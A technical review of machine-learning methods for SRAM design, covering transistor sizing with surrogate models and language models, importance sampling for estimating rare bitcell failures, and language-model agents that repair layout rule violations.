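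Each design's score was the logarithm of its noise margin divided by the product of its power, delay and the square root of its area. Without the logarithm, all seven search methods raised the starting design's score by a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs, came first, and Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement came fifth. The gap between first and last was only about 11%, so the choice of method mattered much less than using any of the seven.

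Reorganising the memory from 1,024 arrays of 16 × 16 cells into 128 arrays of 64 × 32 accounted for about 84% of the improvement in the score, and changing the transistors accounted for the rest. The large share from reorganising is partly due to a poor starting point, since few designers would split 32 kilobytes into 1,024 arrays. The result is still relevant to a foundry, because memory designers there rarely change the bitcell.

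### Searching over circuit type and sizes together

OpenYield and OpenOpt both assume a 6T cell. In OpenYieldV2, Wang, Ma and colleagues made the cell type a variable too. Their team includes several people from each earlier project, and they released the work in November 2026, ahead of a conference in January 2027.

It can choose between a 6T cell and a ten-transistor (10T) cell. The 10T cell is less likely to flip during a read because it uses Schmitt triggers, inverters whose switching voltage shifts to resist a change of state. At a supply of 0.5 volts, the 10T cell had a read noise margin of 0.110 volts, compared with 0.071 for the 6T cell, but one component of its read delay was 46% longer. It also takes up more space. The best transistor sizes differ between the two cell types, so a search over sizes alone can't determine which type to use.

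The researchers used TabPFN as the surrogate, a neural network that other researchers had trained to make predictions from small tables of data. Given a table of simulated designs and their results, it predicts the results for new designs without further training, whereas a Gaussian process needs its kernel refitted as data accumulates. TabPFN also takes the cell type as another column in the table, while a Gaussian process needs someone to define a distance between cell types such as 6T and 10T.

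TabPFN was also better at ranking designs. With 300 simulated designs, its average Kendall correlation with the simulator was above 0.94, so it put about 97% of pairs in the right order. The Gaussian process and four other models stayed below 0.80, or 90% of pairs, even with 1,000 designs. That is weak for a Gaussian process on circuit data, and a better kernel might narrow the gap.

Data on one cell type also helped with the other. With only 50 simulated 10T designs, TabPFN's error was 10.2%. Adding 500 designs with 6T cells reduced it to 5.7%.

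OpenYieldV2 simulates 500 designs at the start. During the search, it evaluates 1,000 candidates with TabPFN alone and does not use expected improvement. An evolutionary algorithm first explores cell types, threshold voltages, array shapes and sizes together. The software then picks a varied set of good designs, keeps their discrete choices and adjusts the transistor sizes in small steps, giving most weight to whichever goal has done worst relative to the starting design.

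Wang, Ma and colleagues compared this method with four evolutionary algorithms and three forms of Bayesian optimisation, all using the same TabPFN surrogate. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of designs that a Pareto front beats, so higher is better. Their headline result is a 17.3% gain over the strongest baseline with a fixed cell type, in this case 10T. When the same seven baselines could also choose the cell type, the best reached a hypervolume of 0.993, and the new method's 1.045 was 5% higher.

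A fairer test of joint search is to give each cell type half the budget, search them separately and merge the results. The researchers did this under three sets of conditions, with three runs of each:

| Conditions | 6T only | 10T only | Separate searches, merged | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C, 1.1 V, SNM at least 0.20 V | 0.648 ± 0.011 | 0.358 ± 0.007 | 0.731 ± 0.018 | 0.739 ± 0.023 |
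| 25 °C, 1.1 V, SNM at least 0.25 V | 0.485 ± 0.039 | 0.366 ± 0.022 | 0.624 ± 0.019 | 0.631 ± 0.039 |
| 0 °C, 1.0 V, SNM at least 0.25 V | 0.402 ± 0.041 | 1.186 ± 0.028 | 1.109 ± 0.065 | 1.208 ± 0.036 |

In the first two rows, joint search is ahead by about 1%, which is well within the variation between runs. In the third, it beats the merged searches by 9% because almost all the good designs use 10T cells, and the separate searches spent half their budget on 6T cells. Searching only 10T cells did nearly as well there. The results are therefore good evidence for considering both cell types, at least in the first two cases, but weak evidence for searching them jointly.

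The researchers then simulated seven of the resulting designs, and all seven met the limits on noise margin, delay and power. One 6T design had a delay of 1.78 nanoseconds, compared with 4.48 for the initial design, and it also used less power and area and had a larger noise margin. The simulations assumed typical transistors at 25 °C and 1.0 volt, and the researchers calculated area with a formula. The simulations used FreePDK45, an academic model of a 45-nanometre process. That process is many generations behind N2, and its transistors have neither fins nor nanosheets.

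### OpenRAM and OpenGCRAM

The next step is to turn the chosen values into a layout, which OpenRAM, a free memory compiler, does for SRAM. *OpenGCRAM* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRAM builds the whole macro from a few user settings, runs the layout checks and resizes driver circuits to suit the cell.

OpenRAM doesn't search for a better design. Wang, Ma and colleagues note that the user supplies the cell type and transistor dimensions, and the compiler doesn't change them. A user can write a search program that runs OpenRAM repeatedly, but each new set of cell dimensions may need a new drawing.

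To move OpenRAM to another process, a developer has to write a file with the transistor models, layers and basic design rules, and draw the bitcell, sense amplifier, write driver and flip-flop by hand. If the layout fails its checks, the developer adjusts the code that places and connects the parts. After that, OpenRAM can generate macros without further drawing. Wang, Yan and colleagues did this for TSMC's 40-nanometre process, but a confidentiality agreement prevented them from releasing the process file and some of the cells, so another team would have to repeat part of the work.

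The OpenGCRAM compiler adds gain-cell memory, which stores a bit as charge and can use two transistors instead of six. The silicon version of the cell is 31% smaller than the six-transistor cell in the OpenGCRAM paper, but it loses its data within microseconds unless refreshed.

The compiler's results showed that cell area alone is a poor guide to the area of a complete memory. In the 2025 version, gain-cell memories were larger than SRAM at every capacity the team built, up to 16 kilobits, because they had separate circuits for reading and writing. The team estimated that they would be smaller than SRAM only above 256 kilobits. In *Heterogeneous Memory Design Exploration for AI Accelerators* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), they became smaller at about 1 kilobit.

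### Language models that size circuits

Unlike a Gaussian process, a language model starts the search with some knowledge of circuits. There seem to be no published results on using language models to size an SRAM's transistors. The closest tests are on amplifiers, oscillators and logic gates, which resemble some of the circuits around an SRAM array.

*EEsizer* (2025) describes a test of eight language models on six circuits. The models proposed transistor sizes, received simulation results and tried again, up to 20 times. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, met the targets in every run.

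*AutoSizer* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. Its language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the circuit, identifies which sizes matter, sets a range for each, and picks a conventional search algorithm to choose the final sizes. If the search stalls, the language model changes the ranges. For one amplifier, it reduced the number of possible combinations in the first round from 6,561 to 80.

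On the hardest circuits in its benchmark, AutoSizer met the targets in every trial, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation met them in half. Both methods had 300 simulations. AutoSizer found its best design after an average of 64 simulations, compared with 151 for Bayesian optimisation, but its total running time was only about a fifth shorter.

The language model could also make the results worse by narrowing the search to the wrong ranges. On five circuits, the researchers removed the step in which it analyses the circuit but still let it narrow the ranges, and the average score fell by 19%. When they removed the narrowing as well, leaving a larger space to search, the score was only 6% below that of the full system.

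*CRAFT* (November 2026) describes a language-model agent that looks up transistor behaviour in precomputed tables, so it needs few simulations. The agent met the targets in every run on the same hard circuits, taking about a quarter of the time AutoSizer took with the same language model. On a larger amplifier, two example runs with the tables took 29 and 34 minutes, and a run that used a simulator instead took 53. These are short times for a difficult circuit, but an SRAM designer would also need the result to hold across millions of cells and thousands of macro shapes.

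### How the search goes wrong

A surrogate is least reliable far from its training data. At a width of 1,000 nanometres, the Gaussian process in the worked example predicts 110 ps, give or take 10, which is what the designer assumed at the start. The large uncertainty at least shows that the prediction is unreliable. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that neural-network surrogates lose accuracy where samples are sparse and at the edges of the range. OpenYieldV2's search uses TabPFN's predictions but not their uncertainty.

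Searching makes such errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5%. The candidate with the best prediction will then look about 16% better than it is. Engineers can detect this by simulating the chosen design and comparing the result with the prediction. A loop that simulates each chosen candidate makes this comparison automatically, but a search with fixed training data needs a separate check at the end.

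A design can also fail because the search left out a corner, even if the simulations are accurate. In tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, the read delay of a 6T memory was 0.46 nanoseconds at −40 °C and 0.8 volts, but 2.63 nanoseconds at 125 °C and 0.6 volts. A search that covered only the first condition could return a design that was far too slow in the second. *OpenACMv2* (2026) avoids this by scoring each cell on its worst results across a set of corners, which requires more simulations per candidate. Another approach uses fewer simulations by searching only at the few corners that look worst, simulating the final design at every corner, and repeating the search with any corner where the design fails.

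The simulator's models can also be wrong or incomplete. Shen and colleagues found that leaving out the resistance and capacitance of the wires reduced the calculated read delay of a 256-row array from 3.27 to 0.175 nanoseconds. With such a model, long bitlines seem to add almost no delay, so nothing in the search discourages them. Designs optimised with simplified models performed poorly when the researchers simulated them with realistic models, and some missed their timing limits.

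Another warning sign is that OpenOpt's best design contradicts basic circuit theory. Its access transistor is 162 nanometres wide and its pull-down only 72. A stable read normally needs a pull-down stronger than the access transistor, yet the reported noise margin rose from 0.273 to 0.290 volts. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to a higher threshold voltage in the pull-up transistor, but that weakens the pull-up, which usually makes a read less stable. For a starting cell with the same sizes, Shen and colleagues reported a read margin of 0.17 volts. OpenOpt may therefore be using a noise margin that doesn't represent a read properly, in which case the search could have favoured designs that benefit from the error. Simulating a read of the best design with fast NMOS and slow PMOS transistors would be a good way to check.

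## Estimating how often a memory cell will fail

A design can pass at every corner and still have cells that fail because of chance differences between neighbouring transistors. Because a large memory repeats its bitcell hundreds of millions of times, designers have to estimate failure rates as low as one in a billion. Simulating cells at random until enough fail would take months, so researchers have spent two decades looking for faster methods, many of which use machine learning.

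### Why identical cells differ

Engineers draw every bitcell in an array with the same shapes, but the factory never makes two exactly alike. Much of the difference is in the transistors' threshold voltage. In flat transistors, one cause is the random placement of dopant atoms in the channel, the strip of silicon under the gate. Shen and colleagues note that a 20-nanometre transistor has only about 100 of these atoms. A random count of that size typically varies by about 10, so one transistor may have 90 and its neighbour 110. Transistors with fins or nanosheets usually have few dopants in the channel, but their threshold voltage still varies because of metal grains in the gate and small differences in shape.

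Transistors with smaller gates vary more in threshold voltage. Shen and colleagues put the standard deviation at 2 to 4 millivolt-micrometres divided by the square root of the gate area. The pull-up transistor in their starting cell is 90 nanometres wide and 50 nanometres long, so its standard deviation is 30 to 60 millivolts. They say a shift of 30 millivolts can be enough to make a marginal cell fail.

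### Read, write and hold failures

A cell can fail in several ways:

- In a read failure, reading the cell flips its bit.
- In a write failure, the cell keeps its old bit.
- In a hold failure, the cell loses its bit while the wordline is low, for example because the supply voltage has dropped.
- In an access failure, the cell keeps its bit but discharges the bitline too slowly for the sense amplifier.

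To find a cell's static noise margin, designers plot the output voltage of one inverter against its input, then add the other inverter to the same graph with the axes swapped. In a working cell, the two curves cross three times and form two loops, one for each stored value. The margin is the side length of the largest square that fits inside the smaller loop. During a read, the access transistors shrink the loops, so the read margin is smaller than the hold margin. In Shen and colleagues' starting cell, the hold margin is 0.33 volts, about twice the read margin. A write has to remove one of the loops, and the write margin measures how easily it does so.

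In *Two Fast Methods for Estimating the Minimum Standby Supply Voltage*, Wang, Singhee and colleagues (2010) simulated thousands of cells and found that the hold margin for each stored value closely followed a normal distribution. As they lowered the supply voltage, the average margin fell linearly while the spread hardly changed. If the average is 180 millivolts and the standard deviation, or sigma, is 30 millivolts, a margin of zero is six standard deviations below the average, and engineers call this a six-sigma cell.

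The estimated failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Breaking the Simulation Barrier*, a 2008 paper by Dolecek, Qazi and colleagues, counted a cell as failed when its margin reached zero. Shen and colleagues count a cell as failed if its read or write margin is below 50 millivolts or its hold margin is below 100 millivolts. If the cell in the example needed a margin of at least 50 millivolts, it would be a 4.3-sigma cell and would fail more than 7,000 times as often.

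### What six sigma means for a whole chip

For a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than six sigma out on one side is about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each of N cells fails independently with probability p, the share of chips with no failing cell is

Y = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

TSMC's N5 and N2 qualification memories each held 256 megabits, or about 2.7 × 10⁸ cells. With six-sigma cells, such a chip has 0.26 failing cells on average, and about 77% of chips have none.

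Throwing away the other 23% would be expensive, so designers add redundancy. A macro may have a few spare rows or columns, and when a test finds a bad cell, the chip redirects that address to a spare. Error-correcting codes do a similar job by storing extra bits from which the chip can reconstruct a wrong one. Dolecek and colleagues calculate the yield of a memory that can tolerate up to R bad cells by adding up the chances of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to R:

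Y = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), for k = 0 to R

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of N. On the 256-megabit chip, being able to repair one cell raises the yield from 77% to 97%, and being able to repair two raises it to 99.7%. The gain is smaller in practice because dust and other manufacturing defects use up spares too. Spares also can't help with a cell that passes the factory test and fails later in a hot server.

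Redundancy can compensate for a small error in p but not a large one, and a small error in sigma causes a large error in p. If the cell is really a 5.7-sigma cell, 5% worse than the designers thought, it fails six times as often as they predicted. The share of perfect chips drops to 20%, and allowing one repair per chip brings the usable share to only 52%. Dolecek and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 5% error in sigma changes the predicted yield of a memory with three repairs from 93% to 38%.

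### Why random simulation takes too long

The obvious way to estimate p is Monte Carlo simulation. The software draws random values for all the transistor variations, simulates the cell, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the fraction of runs that fail. To get a standard error of ε, as a fraction of p, it needs about

N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

runs. For a six-sigma cell and an error of 10%, that is 10¹¹ runs. At one second each on 10,000 processor cores, they would take 117 days for a single corner. All 45 corners of the earlier example would take more than 14 years.

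A simulation of a few thousand cells produces almost no samples beyond 3.5 sigma, so it provides little evidence of whether a normal curve fitted to those samples remains accurate at six sigma. Wang, Singhee and colleagues found that the lowest voltage at which a cell holds its data has a lopsided distribution with a long tail, even though the underlying noise margins look normal. A normal curve fitted to that voltage would predict too few bad cells.

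### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The software draws its samples from a different distribution, q, which is concentrated where cells fail. It gives each failing sample a weight equal to how likely that sample is under the real distribution, p(x), divided by how likely it is under q:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

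I is 1 if the cell fails and 0 if it works. The estimate, averaged over many repetitions, is correct for any q that can reach every failing cell. A good choice of q greatly reduces the number of runs needed.

Take a cell with one source of variation, x, which fails when x is above 6. Moving the average of the samples from 0 to 6 makes about half of them fail. The weight becomes

w(x) = e^(18 − 6x)

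so a failing sample at 6.2 counts as about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ of a failure. The weights vary much less than the all-or-nothing results of plain sampling do, and a 10% error now takes about 690 runs instead of 10¹¹.

A real bitcell has at least six sources of variation, one for each transistor, and the designers don't know in advance which combination causes failures. If the failure boundary is flat and six sigma away, pointing the shift 10 degrees off raises the number of runs needed from 690 to about 2,300, and pointing it 30 degrees off raises the number to more than nine million. In a space with hundreds of variables, a random direction is almost always close to 90 degrees off.

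A cell can also have several separate failure regions. Weak access transistors cause write failures and strong ones cause read failures, so no single shift covers both. A cell designed to be symmetrical has two regions for each type of failure, one for a stored 0 and one for a stored 1.

### The methods of 2006 to 2010

Three IBM engineers, Joshi, Kanj and Nassif, described mixture importance sampling for memory cells in a patent filed in March 2006. Their software searches for failing combinations and centers the new sampling distribution on their average. If there are several failure regions, it moves outwards in random directions until cells fail, and uses the closest region. *Sparse regression driven mixture importance sampling for memory design* describes a later version that first samples uniformly across the chosen range, then fits a regression model to those simulations.

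Dolecek and colleagues instead looked for the most likely way for a cell to fail. They tried 10,000 combinations of shifts in the six threshold voltages, kept those on the edge of failure, and chose one with a small total distance from the average, measured in sigmas. They then ran importance sampling around it. For a cell on a 32-nanometre process model with a 400-millivolt supply, the method estimated a failure rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ in under two hours. Forty million Monte Carlo runs gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and took two months. They report a 10,000-fold saving, but their table lists 10,000 runs against 40 million, a factor of 4,000, or 2,000 if the search is included.

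In the same work, the team handled several failure regions by treating reading a 0, reading a 1, writing a 0 and writing a 1 as four separate problems, each with its own shift. This works well when designers can list the ways a cell fails. *Beyond the Yield Barrier* (2024) calls methods based on such shifts the de facto industry standard.

*Statistical blockade* (Singhee and Rutenbar, 2007) uses a classifier that learns from a small batch of simulations which combinations of variations lead to extreme results. The software then draws many more random cells, discards those that the classifier puts safely in the ordinary range, and simulates the rest. The filter is deliberately loose so that borderline cells are still simulated. Finally, the software fits a standard extreme-value curve to the tail and extends it to rarer events. This was 10 to 100 times faster than Monte Carlo. The 2010 version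 repeats the filtering to reach further into the tail, and treats failures with a stored 0 and a stored 1 separately because they lie in different regions. Wang, Singhee and colleagues reported savings of up to four or five orders of magnitude at six sigma.

Memory makers and software suppliers have their own methods for estimating failure rates. *Multiple Shift-vector Importance Sampling Method using Support Vector Machine and Clustering*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues at Samsung, describes a method for DRAM that combines a classifier with an algorithm that groups similar samples, to set several shifts at once.

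*Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (Jonsson and Lelong, 2022) gives results from Siemens EDA, where Jonsson works. The software simulates 1,000 cells, shifts the sampling distribution towards the slowest fifth and repeats, moving closer to the failure region each time. For the write delay of a six-transistor cell with 36 variables, three batches reached events with probabilities of about 1.5 × 10⁻³, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. The final estimate was 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ after 8,000 runs. The vendor puts the speed-up over Monte Carlo at 5,200 times, but the 40 million Monte Carlo runs in that comparison come from a formula. Nobody ran them for this test, so the speed-up shows how quickly the estimate settled without confirming that it was right.

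### OpenYield and the tests on arrays

Most academic work on SRAM yield used simple circuits. Shen and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and found that more than 85% left out effects that matter in real arrays. Their OpenYield suite includes wire resistance, leakage from unselected cells and variation in the surrounding circuits. It varies three properties of each transistor, so a six-transistor cell has 18 variables and an array of 32 rows and two columns has 1,152.

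They used the suite to test the 2008 method and three later forms of importance sampling on write delay. On a single cell, the 2008 method gave a failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, close to the Monte Carlo figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, with an eighth of the runs. On the 32 × 2 array, it gave 9.6 × 10⁻³, 44 times the Monte Carlo figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, an overestimate that would lead a designer who relied on it to make the cells larger than necessary.

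The most accurate method on that array, adaptive clustering and sampling, gave an estimate 3.5 times too low. Shen and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to Monte Carlo, but their results don't support this. The Monte Carlo figure is uncertain too, since 128,500 runs at that rate contain only about 28 failures, but that would explain an error of perhaps 20%. The reported statistical spread for all four methods was 5% to 7%.

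*OpenACM* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when using OpenYield with the 2008 method. The method needed 10 to 18 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo, but its estimated failure rates were too low by a factor of 3.8 for arrays with 32 rows and 2.6 for arrays with 64 rows. The Monte Carlo runs included well over 100 failures in each case, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

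### Finding the failure region with a pretrained network

Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, used TabPFN to improve the aim. This is the same pretrained network that Wang, Ma and colleagues used to predict the performance of candidate designs. Here its job is only to estimate how likely a given combination of variations is to fail. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate random samples and label each as a pass or a failure.
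2. Give TabPFN up to 1,024 labelled examples. Failures go in first, because there are so few of them.
3. Score new candidates by how likely they are to occur and how likely TabPFN thinks they are to fail.
4. Take the 50 best, centre a new sampling distribution on their average, and stretch it in the directions in which they differ.
5. Draw some samples from this distribution and some from the original one, simulate them, and update the weighted estimate.
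6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the estimate stops changing.

TabPFN's guesses affect which cases the software simulates, but the software calculates the final estimate from the simulated failures and their weights. A poor guess therefore wastes simulation runs, and a bad enough one can also make the estimate wrong.

The team tested read delay on five OpenYield arrays with 108 to 1,152 variables. The method needed between 7.7 and 59 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo, with errors of 0.1% to 5.9%. On the array with 576 variables, the whole calculation took 7.5 hours instead of six days. When the researchers replaced TabPFN with other classifiers on the 864-variable array, the error rose from 0.1% to between 29% and 74%. The 0.1% is partly luck, because the Monte Carlo figure is based on about 450 failures and is uncertain by nearly 5%, but the difference from the other classifiers is much larger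 than that.

HOLMES needed 1.6 to 3.1 times fewer runs than the 2008 method on the same arrays, and it was more accurate on all of them. This saving is smaller than the one over Monte Carlo, but it is a better guide to the benefit for a company that already uses importance sampling.

All of these tests had failure rates of 0.26% to 3.6%, millions of times higher than the six-sigma rate. The method's first step relies on ordinary random samples to find some failures. A few thousand samples are enough at 0.26%, but at one in a billion they would almost certainly contain none, and TabPFN would have no failures to learn from. The software would need another way to find its first failures, such as the stages that Jonsson and Lelong use. The method also assumes that one failure region dominates.

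### Sharing simulations between corners

A cell that is slow at one corner is often slow at another, so simulations at one should help predict the other. In *Breaking the Tuning Barrier*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN the voltage and temperature as extra inputs and used one model for five corners. For arrays with 576 or more variables, a simpler model first selected the most important, usually about 48.

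TabPFN predicts the read delay of each sample and how uncertain the prediction is. The software simulates samples with high uncertainty and a predicted delay near the limit, since these are the ones it is most likely to misclassify as passing or failing. It then estimates the yield from a million predictions, nearly all for cells it has never simulated.

The researchers used a 16 × 2 array to test how much simulations from one corner improved yield estimates at the others. With 50 simulations from the typical corner alone, the error in the estimated yield at that corner was 21.8%. Adding 50 from each of the other four corners cut it to 6.0%. A team has to simulate the other corners anyway, so this improvement requires no extra simulations. At the corner with slow NMOS and fast PMOS transistors, the error fell from 100% to 43% and was still 43% in the full test, where the true yield was only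 0.14%.

On the other three arrays, the average error in the predicted yield was between 0.11% and 1.1%. Measuring the error in yield makes the method look more accurate than it is for rare failures. On the 16 × 2 array at the slow corner, it predicted a yield of 96.6% when the true figure was 96.1%. The yield was off by only 0.5%, but the predicted share of failing arrays was 3.4% instead of 3.9%, or 13% too low. At six sigma, a million predictions would contain 0.001 failures on average, so the software would nearly always report a failure rate of zero. The method is useful for comparing corners early in a design, but in this form it can't certify a large memory.

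The table below shows some of the results from 2025 and 2026. All are for OpenYield circuits on an academic model of a 45-nanometre process.

| Source and method | Circuit | Variables | Reduction in runs | Failure rate compared with Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2008 method | one cell | 18 | 8× | 13% too low |
| Shen and colleagues, adaptive clustering | 32 × 2 | 1,152 | 22× | 72% too low |
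| Zhou and colleagues, 2008 method | 32 × 2 | not given | 10× | 73% too low |
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues, HOLMES | 3 × 2 | 108 | 59× | 0.3% too high |
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues, HOLMES | 8 × 8 | 1,152 | 7.7× | 5.9% too high |
| Xing, Huang and colleagues, TabPFN at one corner | 8 × 2 | 288 | 24× | 9% too low |

Many older learned methods also need careful adjustment. Xing, Huang and colleagues changed the settings of four competing methods by up to 20% and ran each on the same array. One method's error ranged from 19% to 111%, and another needed from 42,000 to 245,000 simulations. An engineer who has to readjust the software for every revision loses some of the time it saves.

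### Missed failure regions

The worst mistake is to miss a failure region, because the result gives no sign of it. Suppose a cell fails when one variable is above six sigma, and also when a second, independent variable is above five. The software finds the six-sigma region and centres its samples there. After 690 runs, it reports a failure rate of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with an error of 10%. The true rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times higher. The chance that any of the 690 samples lands in the five-sigma region is about 1 in 5,000. A 256-megabit chip would have 77 failing cells on average instead of the predicted 0.26, far more than a few spares can repair.

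*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) states that a valid estimate requires a sampling distribution that covers all the failures. A normal distribution always meets this condition in theory because it extends to infinity in every direction, but reaching a region far from its centre can still take millions of samples.

Xing, Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of error in practice and call it false convergence. On the array with 756 variables, a competing method named OPT settled on a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, while the Monte Carlo figure was 8.8 × 10⁻³, almost 800 times higher. OPT stopped because its recent estimates agreed with each other, which was all its stopping rule checked. The researchers attribute the error to a badly placed sampling distribution, not a second region, but either cause can give the designer a failure rate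 that is far too low.

Several checks reduce the risk, but none is complete. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers takes little computation, but it may keep missing the same region if the search always starts the same way. Mixing in samples from the original distribution, as HOLMES does, keeps the weights from becoming extreme but finds only common failures. In the example above, 1,000 such samples would have a 0.03% chance of hitting the five-sigma region. Doubling the spread of those samples is much more effective, because the region is then only 2.5 sigma away and about six of the 1,000 would fail. This is harder with hundreds of variables, because doubling the spread of all of them at once produces mostly cells that would never occur in manufacturing.

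Designers can also run a separate search for each type of failure, as Dolecek and colleagues did, or use a method that looks for several regions at once. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a set of learned distributions for the second approach, intended for reliability problems in general. Jonsson and Lelong warn that their staged search can fail to advance when a circuit has several equally strong failure modes.

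If a classifier decides which samples to skip, the team should simulate some of the skipped ones. Choosing them at random isn't enough, because if 1,000 randomly chosen samples all pass, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of the skipped samples would fail. Samples far from the average, or in places where the classifier has few examples, are more likely to reveal a mistake.

The most direct check before manufacturing is to tighten the limit until failures are common enough for Monte Carlo, and see whether the two methods agree. A shorter permitted read delay might raise the failure rate to one in 10,000, where a million runs give a 10% error. Agreement is good evidence that the software works on the circuit, but a different region may cause most of the failures at the real limit. A 256-megabit test chip would have dozens of bad cells, enough to reveal the error in the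 example, but by then the team would have paid for the masks.

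## Drawing the layout and clearing rule violations

Once a team has settled on transistor sizes, layout engineers turn the schematic into a drawing that the factory can print. Software checks the drawing and usually finds rule violations, which the engineers have to fix. Language-model agents can now fix many of these violations and draw some small circuits from scratch, but nearly all published tests are on circuits other than memory.

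### What a memory layout contains

A layout is a long list of shapes, mostly rectangles, each with coordinates and a layer. The lower layers define strips of silicon and the gates that cross them, and each crossing forms a transistor. The layers above hold metal wires, and small vertical connections called vias join one layer to the next.

The array of bitcells takes up most of an SRAM macro's layout. The row decoder and wordline drivers usually run along one side of the array, and the sense amplifiers, write drivers and other column circuits run along the top or bottom. Engineers draw each part once and place copies, so a macro with 200,000 transistors may need only a few dozen original drawings.

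The layout team and process engineers draw the bitcell together by hand because its size matters and it breaks the ordinary rules. A cell 210 nanometres wide and 100 high would have the 0.021 µm² area of TSMC's N2 cell. Making it one nanometre narrower would shrink the whole array by about 0.5%. The process engineers tune the printing and etching steps for this one pattern, so they can allow tighter spacing in it than elsewhere. If the layout team moves an edge, the process engineers may have to repeat that work.

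The surrounding circuits have to fit the bitcell's pitch, the distance at which the bitcell repeats. With the dimensions above, a wordline driver can be only 100 nanometres high, or 400 if the designers group the drivers of four rows. A sense amplifier that serves four columns has 840 nanometres of width. If it needs 900, the engineers must either make it taller or spread the columns apart, which makes the array 7% wider.

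*LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) puts the time for drawing an analog layout by hand at about an hour per transistor. At that rate, 30 original cells of 20 transistors each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The array adds almost no drawing time because it consists of copies. An agent could therefore save time mainly on the surrounding circuits, both in the first drawing and whenever a revised rule or transistor size forces the engineers to redraw them.

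### What the two checks test

A design rule check tests only the layout's geometry. Its rules set minimum widths, gaps and areas, as well as enclosure, which is how far a wire must extend beyond a via. The foundry describes the rules in a manual and supplies them as a program called a rule deck. *Rule2DRC* (2026) tests how well language models write such programs, using 1,000 examples, some from a real 130-nanometre process.

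The layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) tests whether the drawing contains the intended circuit. The software finds the transistors in the drawing, follows the wires between them and compares the result with the schematic.

A layout can pass either check and fail the other. Two wires that run too close together break a design rule, but the circuit still matches the schematic because the wires don't touch. A missing via usually breaks no design rule, but it leaves a connection open, so the circuit no longer matches the schematic. Neither check calculates a voltage or a delay.

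### One violation and its repair

Suppose a rule requires 20 nanometres between the ends of two wires on the same track, and two wire ends in a sense amplifier are only 16 nanometres apart. (These figures are invented because foundries keep the real ones confidential.) The checker adds an entry to its report. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) describes a format in which each entry has a rule name such as "V0.M1.AUX.3", a short description, the type of geometry and the coordinates. Here the geometry would be an edge pair, the two wire ends that face each other.

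Shortening a wire by 4 nanometres can clear one violation but create another. If a via is 7 nanometres from the end of that wire, only 3 remain after the change, and the enclosure rule requires 5. Moving the via by 2 nanometres fixes the enclosure but may bring the via too close to its neighbour.

An engineer might instead move the wire to another track. The layout could then pass both checks, because the spacing is legal and the connections haven't changed, but the move could still harm the circuit. A detour on one side of a sense amplifier adds capacitance to that side only, which biases the comparison between the two bitlines and slows the read, as mismatched transistors do. Moving a transistor can also change its behaviour through layout-dependent effects.

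Repeated cells also make violations harder to fix in memory. Editing one sense amplifier changes every copy, and because some copies have different neighbours, a fix that works for one may cause a violation at another. Engineers also have to stop any repair software from changing the bitcell, which breaks some standard layout rules on purpose.

### From NVCell to language-model agents

Commercial tools already fix some violations automatically (*AgentDRC*, 2026). *SCALE* (Ho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says these tools rely on hand-tuned templates, which can't keep up as more rules depend on the surrounding shapes. Some research programs express the rules as equations and solve them, but somebody has to write new equations for each node.

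NVIDIA's *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) learned from the checker instead of using the equations. It laid out standard cells, the small logic gates from which engineers build digital circuits. It first arranged the transistors by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as the search goes on. A genetic algorithm then combined and altered candidate wirings, and a reinforcement-learning program repaired each one by adding pieces of metal on the lowest wiring layer. The program received a small penalty for each step and a large reward for reducing the number of violations.

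The researchers trained the repair program on a single flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit between clock cycles. It also worked on the other cells they tried, because violations are local and similar patterns recur. NVCell produced clean layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 cells. About 15% of these were narrower than the versions in the industrial library, and less than 2% were wider.

By 2024, NVIDIA's researchers had added a language model that suggested which transistors NVCell should group. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reports cells up to 19.4% smaller and 23.5% more clean layouts on a 2-nanometre process.

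An agent uses a language model to choose the edits themselves. The usual loop is:

1. The agent reads the violation report and looks up the rule and the shapes around the error.
2. It proposes an edit, such as moving one edge by 4 nanometres.
3. The software applies the edit and runs the DRC, and preferably LVS as well.
4. If the violation is gone and nothing else has broken, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes or revises the edit and tries again with the new report.

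NVCell also proposed changes and checked them, but its repair program had a fixed set of moves and learned the rules only through rewards. An agent can read a rule it has never seen and choose any edit, which should help a memory team at the start of a new node, when the foundry is still revising the rules.

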